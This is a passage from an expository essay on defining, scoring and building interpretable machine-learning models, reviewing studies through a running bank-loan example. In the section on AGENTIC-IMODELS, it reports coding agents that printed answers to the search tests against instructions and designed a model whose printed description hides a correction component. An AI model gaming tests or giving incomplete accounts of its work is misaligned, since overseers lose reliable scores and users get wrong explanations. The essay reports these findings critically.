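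The third premise is that the model combines the concepts in a way the user can follow. It is hard to write down every function that a person can follow, so Barbiero and colleagues describe a class of functions by a transformation that leaves all its members unchanged. For linear functions, the transformation is averaging. With an income of $47,000 Dana would score 44 on the bank's linear model, and with $49,000 she would score 48. The average is 46, which is her score at $48,000. If the model squared her income in thousands instead, the average would be 2,305 and the value at $48,000 would be 2,304. For very small steps, this requirement means that the second derivative is zero. Other classes have their own equations. For example, a limit on features can be written as the requirement that the output not change when an excluded concept does.

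A developer can impose the constraints by adding penalties for breaking them to the error that training minimises, or by building the model so that it cannot break them. For instance, a concept bottleneck model computes its output from the concepts alone. In the simulations, penalties enforced the constraints only approximately and only on data like the training data, while built-in constraints held everywhere.

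The same equations can test existing models. Barbiero and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit, made copies in stronger and stronger red, and asked two vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two copies was redder. The answers were often wrong, and some depended on which image came first. They also used the internal representations of a third model, CLIP, to measure how red it rated each image, and the resulting order differed from the true one. They did recover the order perfectly from Moondream2's own image representations, by matching each test image to the nearest of a series of reference images sorted by redness, so the information was available inside that model.

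They also applied the second constraint to chain-of-thought explanations, the reasoning a language model writes with its answer. For Qwen2.5, the violation was consistently above 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1, so the answers were mostly sensitive to things the written reasoning did not reflect.

Steerling-8B, a language model designed around concepts, did better. It organises its internal state into about 33,000 concepts learned with labels and about 101,000 learned without. The violation fell below 0.1 once the test included the 500 or so most active labelled concepts. But the researchers had removed the unlabelled concepts from the calculation, so the result doesn't show that the complete model relies on 500 named concepts. They also point out that 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect. When they restricted the model to 16 concepts, the dependence was exact, but the model's predictions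 got worse.

### An attempt to avoid the loss of accuracy

That last result is an instance of a general limit. A model that sees the input only through concepts cannot know more than the concepts contain, and a restricted class of functions may not extract all of that. If $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction of the best model that satisfies the premises, then

$$I(Y;\hat{Y}) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;X)$$

When the concepts contain everything relevant and the permitted class includes the best rule, all three quantities are equal and the premises cause no loss of information. Otherwise, the interpretable model can use less information about the outcome than an unrestricted one.

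Barbiero and colleagues derive this loss from the premises themselves, but they argue that a developer can make up for it, so that building in the premises and building an expressive model "need not be alternatives". They propose adding a residual, a second component that sees the whole input and corrects the interpretable part:

$$f(x) = F(c(x)) + r(x)$$

Others had added a residual before, but an unrestricted residual tends to dominate the prediction, because training may improve it more easily than the part that uses concepts. The paper therefore adds two rules. Isolation means the residual has no influence on how the interpretable part learns, so switching the residual off leaves exactly the model one would have trained without it. Consistency means changing a concept by hand has the same effect on the prediction with or without the residual.

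They tested the design on five small language models, which they trained from scratch on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model had four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the four interpretable ones used 623 concepts. They measured accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct next token. They also altered concepts by hand and measured how much the predictions changed.

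| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 4.21 million | Lowest | Not applicable |
| Concepts only | 4.92 million | More than ten times the ordinary model's | Largest |
| Concepts with unrestricted residual | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the concepts-only effect |
| Steerling-style model | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Smallest |
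| Concepts with isolated, consistent residual | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four interpretable models | About twice that of the unrestricted residual |

The new design is better than an unrestricted residual, since it predicts more accurately with fewer parameters and responds more strongly to its concepts. But it does not quite match the ordinary model. When the researchers switched off the residual, which nobody can interpret, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concepts-only model, so nearly all the recovered accuracy had come from the residual.

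Suppose the bank adds a residual network to its linear score. Dana's readable score is 46, the network adds 6, and the bank approves her with 52. The officer still knows that one fewer overdue payment would add 15 points, but she cannot say why Dana got a loan when another applicant with the same income, debt and payment record did not. That breaks the second premise, which says that equal concepts must give equal outputs. Barbiero and colleagues' design satisfies this premise only when the residual is off, though they list it as satisfying the premise. The model is accurate with the residual on, but it meets their definition only with the residual off, which makes it far less accurate. The experiment has not removed the trade-off for this task.

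The design makes the trade-off visible. The bank can tell Dana that 46 points came from the published score and 6 from the network, and it can send an application to a human whenever the network changes the decision. How often this matters depends on the data. Next-word prediction is a hard case because 623 concepts leave out so much of a story. Some researchers argue that lending and medical data are often so noisy that an unreadable component adds little.

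### Who describes the user?

The Standard Interpretable Model needs three facts about the user: which words she has, how she applies each of them, and what kinds of functions she can reason about. The theory takes these facts as given, and in the experiments the researchers supplied them. They used the intensity of a colour in the image file in place of people's judgements of redness, and they used an automatic procedure to extract the 623 concepts from the stories.

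The limit on reasoning was also an assumption, and a generous one. All four interpretable language models connect concepts to tokens by a linear map, which satisfies the third premise for a user who can reason about linear functions. But a linear map from 623 concepts to 2,000 tokens has more than 1.2 million weights. Nobody could work through them all, and even a single token has 623. The theory would allow a stricter limit on the number of concepts per prediction, but the mathematics doesn't determine what that limit should be for a given reader.

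Pan and Zhang encountered the same difficulty in 2021. Their definition requires a description of how a person reaches a decision, and they concluded that nobody can write such a description, even for recognising a handwritten 4. One person may see an angle crossed by a vertical stroke, another may see a stroke and a plus sign, and a third may recognise the digit without any steps. There may be infinitely many such processes, and people are unaware of some of their own.

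So they ask the user instead. Their method trains a neural network one layer at a time and shows the user what each unit in the layer responds to. The user picks the units that correspond to something meaningful. The method freezes those and keeps training the rest until the user has accepted every unit or finds no more to accept. The resulting networks were also harder to fool with deliberately altered images. The exact definition remains an ideal, but the user's judgement decides what goes into the model. A user who recognises each individual unit may still not be able to follow how hundreds of them combine.

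Any description of a user would also have to vary with her purpose. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, someone who wants to make crude changes to a model's behaviour can accept a less detailed explanation than someone who must guarantee its performance. Barbiero and colleagues can handle this by choosing different premises for different tasks, but then the bank would need two descriptions of the same officer, one for when she advises applicants and another for when she checks the model for discrimination.

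Defining interpretability relative to a user therefore leaves part of the question to experiment. Barbiero and colleagues think user studies should inform the choice of premises, and hold that everything after that choice can be calculated. This division could save a lot of work. Suppose the bank tested its officers once and found that they apply thirty terms consistently and can add up points for as many as four of them. A computer could then search thousands of candidate models for the most accurate one within those limits, without further tests of the officers.

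This would only work if the limits stayed the same from one model to the next. Officers who can handle four familiar features may be lost when two of them interact unexpectedly, and after a year of practice they may manage six. If what people can follow depends heavily on the model, the bank would have to test its officers on each new one, and the formula would save little work. The three papers contain no measurements of real users that could show how stable these limits are.

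## Can interpretability be turned into a score and optimised?

Most researchers who train models to be interpretable don't start from a description of the user. They choose a number that a computer can calculate from the model, treat it as a measure of how hard the model is to understand, and add it to the error:

$$\min_{f}\ \text{error}(f)+\lambda\cdot\text{complexity}(f)$$

The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) is zero or more, and a larger weight favours simpler models. A developer can instead use a constraint, either minimising the error among models whose complexity is below some limit or minimising the complexity among models whose error is low enough. Gambhir and colleagues recommend something like the second option for science, where they often prefer the most interpretable model that is just flexible enough for the pattern under study. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance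 Pricing* combines a penalty and a constraint in a general form based on work by Rudin and colleagues (2022). The constraint might be a limit on features, a rule that the price cannot fall as a certain risk rises, or a condition like those Barbiero and colleagues derive from symmetries.

Suppose the bank has trained three models and measured their errors on loans it kept out of training.

| Features | Error | Total with λ = 0.02 | Total with λ = 0.005 |
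|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | **0.24** | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.27 | **0.195** |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.26 |

λ is the extra error that the bank will accept in return for dropping one feature. The two-feature model scores best whenever λ is above 0.01, the five-feature model scores best at λ = 0.005, and the 20-feature model scores best only when λ is below about 0.0007. The mathematics doesn't determine which λ the bank should use.

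Developers usually set such weights by trying several and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Here that would select the 20-feature model, since the procedure compares models only on prediction error and not on how easily people can understand them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that the settings developers adjust to keep models small mostly serve to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely or not closely enough, and are only loosely related to interpretability.

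A limit on the number of features is easier to discuss with a loan officer than a value of λ, but choosing it is just as much a matter of judgement. A limit can also select models that no λ would. If the bank had a ten-feature model with an error of 0.168, a limit of ten features would select it. Under the penalised objective, that model scores better than the five-feature model only if λ is below 0.0004, and better than the 20-feature model only if λ is above 0.0008, so no λ selects it. The bank could avoid choosing a limit or a value of λ in advance by finding the best model at every level of complexity and letting somebody pick one, but it would still need a measure of complexity.

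### Scores computed from the model

The simplest scores count features, rules or the nodes of a tree. (A penalty on a similar count can limit how many internal features of a neural network are active at once.) Anyone who uses such a score assumes that every part takes about the same effort to understand and that the reader can understand the parts one at a time. The score also depends on which parts one counts.

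Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, examined how much that choice matters. They trained hundreds of decision trees on each of three data sets and ranked them by four measures: the number of nodes, the number of features used, the average number of steps to a decision, and the average number of different features used along the way. The best tree by one measure sometimes ranked far down by another.

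Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, combine a count with two other quantities. Their score is for algorithms that learn rules such as "if income is under $30,000 and debt is over $10,000, predict default". It is a weighted average of three terms:

- Predictivity is $1 - L(g)/L(h)$, where $L(g)$ is the model's error and $L(h)$ is the error of a naive baseline, such as always predicting the average.
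- Stability is $2|R\cap R'|/(|R|+|R'|)$, where $R$ and $R'$ are the sets of rules that the algorithm learns from two separate samples. Margot and Luta first sort the cut-offs into broad bins, because otherwise an income limit of $30,100 would count as a different rule from one of $30,200.
- Simplicity compares the total number of conditions in a rule set with the number in the shortest rule set under comparison. The shortest one scores 1, and one that is twice as long scores 0.5.

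They tested five algorithms on six data sets with numerical outcomes. The table shows the results for predicting ozone levels from the weather. The last column shows what the totals would be if simplicity had half the weight and the other terms a quarter each.

| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Equal weights | Half on simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
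| Node Harvest | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Regression tree | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.59 | **0.68** |
| SIRUS | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.29 | **0.63** | 0.54 |

SIRUS came first on all six data sets with equal weights, but on this one it scores below the Covering Algorithm when simplicity gets half the weight. Margot and Luta let the analyst choose the weights, so their score has the same problem as λ, with two free choices instead of one.

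The ranking also depends on which algorithms are compared. If a sixth algorithm produced rule sets half as long as the shortest so far, every existing simplicity score would halve. With equal weights, the Covering Algorithm would then fall from 0.59 to 0.43, below Node Harvest at 0.53, although neither algorithm had changed. Margot and Luta accept that the score has meaning only within a given comparison. They also concede that 100 rules with one condition each get the same simplicity score as one rule with 100 conditions.

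I would question the other two terms more than the count.

Predictivity is accuracy, so an algorithm can become "more interpretable" by predicting better even if nobody finds its rules easier to read. Stability describes the training algorithm. It matters to an officer who has to relearn the rules whenever the bank retrains the model, but not to Dana. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction (2020)*, which introduced a version of SIRUS, calls simplicity, stability and predictivity minimum requirements for an interpretable model. This use of the three terms is more cautious because a model must meet every requirement, whereas in an average a high value on one term can make up for a very low value on another.

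Gambhir and colleagues suggest a measure that would apply to any model. They compare interpretability to description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the model. No program can calculate this length for every model, so in practice researchers have to use the length of a description in a chosen language, and their choice affects which models have short descriptions.

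Description length also doesn't measure the work of running the program. Gambhir and colleagues illustrate why neural networks are opaque by comparing them to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is predictable in principle but not in practice. But such a generator may be only a few lines long, which would make it very interpretable by description length. The bank's rule about the last digit is another short program that means nothing to its reader. Gambhir and colleagues don't offer description length as a finished score, and they call their own ranking of models subjective because users decide what they can interpret.

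### Scores learned from people

Virgolin and colleagues used a survey to find out which parts of a formula people find hard. Each respondent answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Four were about a formula's output, and four were about how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays within bounds. The survey drew 2,672 answers from 334 people, whom the researchers recruited through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. They grouped similar formulas, multiplied the share of correct answers in each group by the respondents' average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the results:

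$$\text{score}=79.1-0.2\,\ell-0.5\,n_{o}-3.4\,n_{nao}-4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of symbols, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines and square roots, and $n_{naoc}$ is the number of times one of these is directly inside another. Adding a variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking a sine lowers it by 4.1 points, and by a further 4.5 if this creates a nesting. A long sum can therefore score as easier to understand than a short formula full of sines, whereas a plain count of symbols would favour the short formula.

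The model explains only about half the variation between the 73 groups of formulas, and it does not account for what the variables mean. The bank's linear score has nine symbols and four operations, so it gets 75.3 points. The sum in the last-digit rule, 7 × income + 3 × debt + overdue payments, also gets 75.3.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the learned score to search for formulas that were both accurate and easy to read, and compared the results with a search that minimised length. In nine of thirteen data sets, the most accurate formulas found with the learned score had significantly lower errors on new data than the most accurate ones found by minimising length. They were often slightly longer but had fewer non-arithmetic operations. The researchers call them "arguably more interpretable", but did not test them on new respondents. They attribute the better accuracy to the search keeping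 a greater variety of formulas when the score takes more factors into account, so the lower errors are not evidence that the formulas are easier to read.

Lage and colleagues measured interpretability by testing people during the search, instead of using a formula. They looked for the model $M$ that maximises $p(X\mid M)\,p(M)$, where $p(X\mid M)$ measures how well the model fits the data $X$ and $p(M)$ is higher for models that people find easier. Taking logarithms turns this product into the usual sum of an error and a penalty. They based $p(M)$ on how quickly people can work out the model's output for a given input.

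Measuring $p(M)$ for each model requires a user study, so the researchers first used a computer to collect many accurate models and then tested only a few on people. After each test, they used a statistical model to estimate response times for the remaining models and choose the next one to test. Over ten rounds with a group of machine learning researchers as participants, response times fell on both data sets. Practice can't explain much of this drop, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster.

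The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and at a tree with the fewest features for predicting income from census records. The search did not use these counts, so the results suggest that different counts matter for different data. In simulations, Lage and colleagues also found that measuring the right quantity on a small sample of inputs can be better than measuring the wrong one exactly.

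The method's main problem is cost. In a pilot study with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, response times varied so much between people that the search would have been too expensive. The researchers therefore recommend testing the people who will use the model, who would probably be more patient and know the task better.

### A language model as the reader

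*AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with a language model. The researchers want to build tools for AI agents that analyse data, so the language model is the target user as well as a cheap stand-in for a human.

In a typical test, they generate data from a known function, such as $3x_0+2x_1$ plus noise, and fit a model to it. GPT-4o then reads only the fitted model's printed description, such as an equation or a tree, and answers a question about the model, for instance what the output would be with $x_0$ at 2 and every other feature at zero. The 200 tests cover which features matter, what the model predicts, how a change in the input would affect the output, which input would give a certain output, and more complicated functions. The score is the share of tests that GPT-4o passes.

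A coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) then searches for better models. It edits the code that defines a type of model, measures the test score and the accuracy on 65 real data sets, and tries again. The agent works with 43 of the tests, and the researchers keep the other 157 to check the results. Nine runs produced 467 new types of model.

Singh and colleagues measure accuracy by average rank, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. Among 16 existing methods, a neural network called TabPFN predicted best, with a rank of 0.16, but passed only 17% of the held-out tests. Ordinary linear regression passed 69%, the most of any existing method, but predicted much less accurately. One of the new models, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and passed 71%. Another passed 80% with a rank of 0.36. The new models are only somewhat easier for GPT-4o to read than linear regression, but they seem to predict far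 better.

Several models printed the answers to the 43 tests even though the instructions forbade it, and their scores dropped on the held-out tests. After the researchers excluded these models, scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65.

The ranking changed little with a different reader. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with GPT-5.4's and 0.85 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. But the scores themselves changed. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM passed only 50% of the tests and TabPFN almost none, often because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the printed text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right.

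Singh and colleagues also checked whether the models help with a task that the score doesn't measure. They used BLADE, a benchmark of 13 data sets, each with a research question and an analysis by human experts. Four AI agents answered the questions first with standard tools alone, then with ten of the new models added. GPT-4o marked the agents' answers from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity by comparing them with the experts' answers.

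| Agent | Standard tools | With the new models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

Marks rose in 51 of the 52 pairings of agent and data set. To check that the agents weren't simply responding to a recommendation, the researchers also pointed them to two existing packages of interpretable models. This changed the marks of the two Copilot agents by no more than 3.4% and raised those of Codex by less than 3%. The gains are good evidence that the new models are useful to these agents, but the evidence would be more convincing if the judge were not the same language model whose test answers guided the search.

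### Printed models that leave something out

HingeEBM has two parts. The first consists of straight-line segments, which the printed text condenses into a single linear equation. The second corrects the errors of the first and is left out of the text. Singh and colleagues give an example using data where a feature $x_2$ adds 1.5 per unit above zero but only 0.3 per unit below. The printed equation has one slope for $x_2$, about 1.54. With $x_2=-2$ and the other features at zero, it gives −3.2, while the function that generated the data gives −0.6. The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is a different method.

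Coding agents produced this design in several separate runs. It resembles the residual that Barbiero and colleagues add to an interpretable model, except that here the reader doesn't know it exists.

Such a model can still pass the tests because the score and the accuracy are measured on different data. The tests use synthetic data, much of it simple, and HingeEBM adds its hidden part only when the visible part leaves enough unexplained. A model could therefore be almost fully visible in the tests but rely heavily on its hidden part for the real data sets. Some tests also take their correct answer from the function that generated the data, so a text that describes the data well can pass even if the model behaves differently.

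This matters less for BLADE, because its questions are about the data. If a researcher wants to know whether gender affects mortgage decisions, an approximate slope may be a good answer even if the model's predictions don't follow it exactly. But Dana wants to know why a particular model rejected her, and an equation that leaves out part of that model could give her the wrong reason.

### Predicting the output without the explanation

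A language model may also predict a model's output correctly without using the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) investigated this problem in ConSim, a method of scoring explanations that Poché and others introduced in 2025.

In ConSim, a language model called the simulator tries to predict the decisions of a text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The simulator may first see 20 texts and the classifier's decisions on them, with or without explanations. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts. The classifier gets half of the texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

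Poché and colleagues tested four simulators on six data sets. Given only the task and the class names, with no examples or explanations, simulators scored above 70% on several data sets. To do so, they must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier. For three of the simulators, concept-based explanations generally raised the score by only one to three percentage points, and written reasons did not reliably improve it. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations. The simulators gave the same answer under two different prompts 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the pair compared, even when one of the prompts contained no explanation.

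The film reviews show most clearly that the simulators were judging the text for themselves instead of predicting the classifier's decision. Without explanations, every simulator matched the true label more than 90% of the time but the classifier's decision only about half the time. Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered the scores.

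ConSim's remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a sham explanation that gives only the real name of each class. The sham contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it scored about 2 points higher than the best genuine method and 14 points higher than no explanation.

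These results come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, on tasks probably covered in their training. Explanations helped more when the task was to distinguish similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own guesses were less reliable. Poché and colleagues conclude only that prior knowledge seems to account for most of the predictions, not that simulators don't use explanations.

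### Repairing the score

The most important control is to test the same reader without the explanation. Suppose a language model can predict 80 of the bank's 100 decisions from general knowledge of lending, and 82 after reading an explanation. The explanation added only two correct predictions. The bank would learn more by testing mainly on applications where its network makes surprising decisions, and Poché and colleagues similarly recommend including extra cases where the classifier is wrong. They also recommend using several simulators, reporting the size of any improvement, and including a sham explanation that reveals the labels. If the sham scores highest, a high score doesn't show that an explanation is good.

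Agentic-imodels is less vulnerable to prior knowledge, because nobody can guess the coefficients of an invented function of $x_0$ and $x_1$. But GPT-4o's lucky guesses show that some tests can be passed without the relevant information. Running every test with a blank text would show how many can be passed this way. The held-out tests already catch models that print memorised answers.

None of these controls would catch HingeEBM's missing part. A program could catch it by calculating the printed equation and comparing the result with the model's predictions on the same real data that the researchers use to measure accuracy. This takes little compute and doesn't need a language model. The tests should also take their correct answers from the fitted model, never from the function that generated the data.

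Even with all these repairs, the score would measure only what a language model can do with the text. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what humans can understand, and the agreement between GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't resolve that uncertainty. Before using such a score to choose models for its loan officers, the bank would have to check that the officers do better with higher-scoring models. It would also have to repeat the check on the models the search produces, since an agent designed those to raise the score.

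## What makes a model with few features understandable?

The bank's linear score is easier to understand than its rule about the last digit, but both use the same three features, so the number of features can't explain the difference. Much of it comes from how a model combines its features and what those features mean. How understandable a model is also depends on what readers want to know, because they can answer some questions about it at a glance and struggle with others.

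### Linear models and trees

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines why people find linear models and decision trees easy to grasp. He asks whether people understand the function a trained model computes, and leaves aside whether that function is true of the world. The models in his examples all output a number, like the bank's score.

People understand a linear model through the form of its equation. Each feature makes its own contribution, and the output is the sum. A given change in a feature has the same effect on the output whatever the values of the other features. One more overdue payment lowers an applicant's score by 15 points whether she earns $20,000 or $200,000, so an officer who knows how changes in the features affect one applicant's score knows how they affect every applicant's.

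A tree doesn't allow this. The officer can learn something from Dana's rejection about applicants with two overdue payments, but nothing about applicants with none, because the tree compares their debt with their income. Räz argues that people instead grasp a tree by seeing how it divides up the applicants. Each group has a short description based on the tree's questions, such as "more than one overdue payment and an income under $60,000", and everyone in the group gets the same answer.

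Räz looked for a mathematical property that could explain both cases and didn't find one. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth or continuous, and their output may rise and then fall as a feature increases. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which have the same output for every applicant.

Two more general types of model keep some of these advantages. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

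$$f(x)=\alpha+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

For example, the bank could let income add points quickly up to $60,000 and slowly after that. An officer could no longer sum up the effect of income in one number, but she could read it off a graph. The same graph would apply to every applicant, because the other features don't change it.

The other type, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), is closer to a tree. It builds a model from pieces that are zero on one side of a cut-off and a sloping line on the other, and it can multiply pieces that belong to different features. The bank might use such a product to deduct points for high debt only when income is below $40,000. Sorting the terms by the number of features in them gives

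$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots$$

The reader can see which features act alone and which pairs affect each other, and can plot both. Terms with three or more features are much harder to plot.

Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from these four types of model. Interpretability decreases as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets larger, as the curve for a single feature gets more complicated, and as features interact in greater numbers or more complicated ways. Counting features mainly measures the number of inputs. The last-digit rule has complicated curves and interactions. Every extra $1,000 of income reverses its decision, and whether the reversal helps the applicant depends on her debt and overdue payments.

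Räz doubts that anyone can combine the four dimensions into a single degree of interpretability. A small tree may involve interactions among five features and still be easy to follow, because each interaction is a series of yes-or-no questions. A generalised additive model has no interactions, but its curves may be hard to describe. Still, he rejects the conclusion that interpretability is ill-defined. Mathematicians prove theorems by many methods and can check each proof. Similarly, he thinks one can say clearly what a reader grasps about a given kind of model.

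Räz bases the four dimensions on textbooks and his own analysis of the models, with no experiments on readers. They are therefore plausible hypotheses about what people find hard, and they don't show how much each one matters.

### Short lists of features and long models

Lipton denies that any type of model is interpretable by nature. In his view, a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with three inputs and two hidden units, for instance, has only 11 parameters, so a person could work out its output by hand in a minute or two.

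Lipton's examples are mostly models with many parts, but a model with few features can also have many parts. A tree can split on the same feature many times, using a different cut-off each time. Räz notes that a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite data set perfectly, and it may need only one feature to do so. Suppose the bank has records of 4,096 past loans, and no two borrowers had the same income. A tree that uses only income could then reproduce the outcome of every loan by dividing the range of incomes into thousands of intervals.

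If the tree is balanced, Dana's own path has only 12 questions, so she could still follow it. But a regulator who wanted to know how income affects the bank's decisions would have to read all 4,095 questions, and would probably give up.

Lipton's other objection is that linear models may need heavily engineered features to predict as well as neural networks, which often work on raw or lightly processed data. In one of his studies, on medical records, linear models came close to the accuracy of a recurrent neural network (a type suited to sequences) only with features that were harder to interpret. A developer may therefore have to choose between understandable inputs and an understandable training procedure.

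Taken to an extreme, this kind of engineering makes the feature count meaningless. The bank could calculate its linear score in advance, call it a "credit index", and approve anyone with an index of 50 or more. That model has one feature instead of three, but it is the same model. The bank could also use the output of its two-hundred-feature neural network as the index, which would give it a one-feature model that nobody would understand.

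### What makes a feature readable

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue from their work in five fields that models are only as interpretable as their features. In one project, they worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the social workers could see how much each feature contributed to it.

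People had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary English, but most of the social workers' confusion and distrust still came from the features, and much less from the model or the type of explanation. One feature was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk score if both parents' dates of birth were missing, and a child welfare expert could not imagine why that would protect a child. The model used more than 400 features, but a model with only these two would have caused the same confusion.

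Zytek and colleagues propose a list of properties that make features useful to people:

| Property | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The user knows the words and codes | x12 |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural to the user | "gender is male: TRUE", instead of "gender: male" |
| Understandable | It refers to a real quantity that the user can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
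| Meaningful | The user has reason to believe that it is related to the outcome | Parents' missing dates of birth |
| Trackable | The user can link it to the original data | A "quality" rating for a car, with no record of its sources |
| Simulatable | The user could recalculate it from the original data | "Test grade over time", which could be a trend or a difference |

They also list abstract concepts, which combine several measurements under a familiar name. The same feature can be too detailed for one reader and not detailed enough for another. People who ran online courses found a concept such as "participation" more useful than separate counts of hours watched and homework attempted. But security analysts looking for hacked computers preferred the original server logs to the features that the developers had calculated from them, and heart surgeons wanted to see a patient's pulse over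 time as well as its average.

Developers often make features less readable to suit the training procedure. They might rescale Dana's income so that the average applicant has an income of zero, or split one category into several yes-or-no features. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such steps before showing the features to anyone. Reversing them is harmless because it changes only how the bank displays the model.

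Some of their other suggestions could make an explanation less faithful. For example, they propose adding a family's referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into a single feature, to give social workers less to read. If the model gives different weights to the three kinds of referral, social workers couldn't tell from the total how one more referral of a given kind would change the score.

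These projects are good evidence that unreadable features can make a simple model hard to understand. They don't show which properties of features matter most, since Zytek and colleagues did not test the properties separately. Other research offers little evidence on this question. Zytek and colleagues found 106 papers that mention interpretable features, but 47 of them did not elaborate, and only one had measured the interpretability of features in a user study.

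### Weights on features that carry no signal

A reader may understand every feature of a short linear model and still draw false conclusions from its weights. Suppose a disease raises the level of a substance in the blood by 10 units, and healthy men have a higher level than healthy women. The disease is equally common in both sexes. (The numbers are invented, but the example follows one in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).)

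| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 60 |
| Men | 70 | 80 |

No cut-off on the blood level alone can separate the ill from the healthy, because a healthy man has a higher level than an ill woman. But a model that subtracts 20 units for men and diagnoses the disease above 55 is always right. The weight of −20 on the feature "male" only corrects the blood level. A reader could take it to mean that men are less likely to be ill, which is false.

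Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. In the simplest case, one feature is the signal plus noise, $x_1=s+d$, and the other is only the noise, $x_2=d$. The best model of the signal is then

$$x_1-x_2=(s+d)-d=s$$

The two weights, 1 and −1, are equally large, although $x_2$ contains no information about $s$ on its own.

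Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn brain researchers. One sensor might pick up brain activity mixed with the heartbeat, and another only the heartbeat. In an extreme case, a surgeon who took the weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place. According to *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, most earlier studies that predicted behaviour from brain data interpreted either the weights or the selected features.

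A suppressor's weight can also be positive and larger than the weight of the feature with the signal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and $x_2$ has one of 0.04. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92, and it gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$.

*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that informative features may receive small weights or none. This matters especially for sparse models, because a training procedure that penalises extra features may keep only one of two features that carry nearly the same information. A reader would be wrong to conclude that the dropped feature is unrelated to the outcome.

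Haufe and colleagues tested whether sparsity helps a model's weights show where a signal is. They simulated recordings from 64 sensors, trained models on 100 such data sets, and compared the weights with the signal's true location. The correlation was 0.44 for a model without any penalty, 0.65 for a sparse model, and 0.76 for a model whose penalty shrank the weights without favouring zeros. All three models gave large weights to an area that contained no signal.

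They then derived a correction for linear models. For a model with a single output, it multiplies the weights $w$ by the covariance matrix of the features, $\Sigma_x$, which records how the features vary together. The result is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the model's output. If the signal and the noise are uncorrelated, with variances $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$, the calculation for $x_1-x_2$ is

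$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

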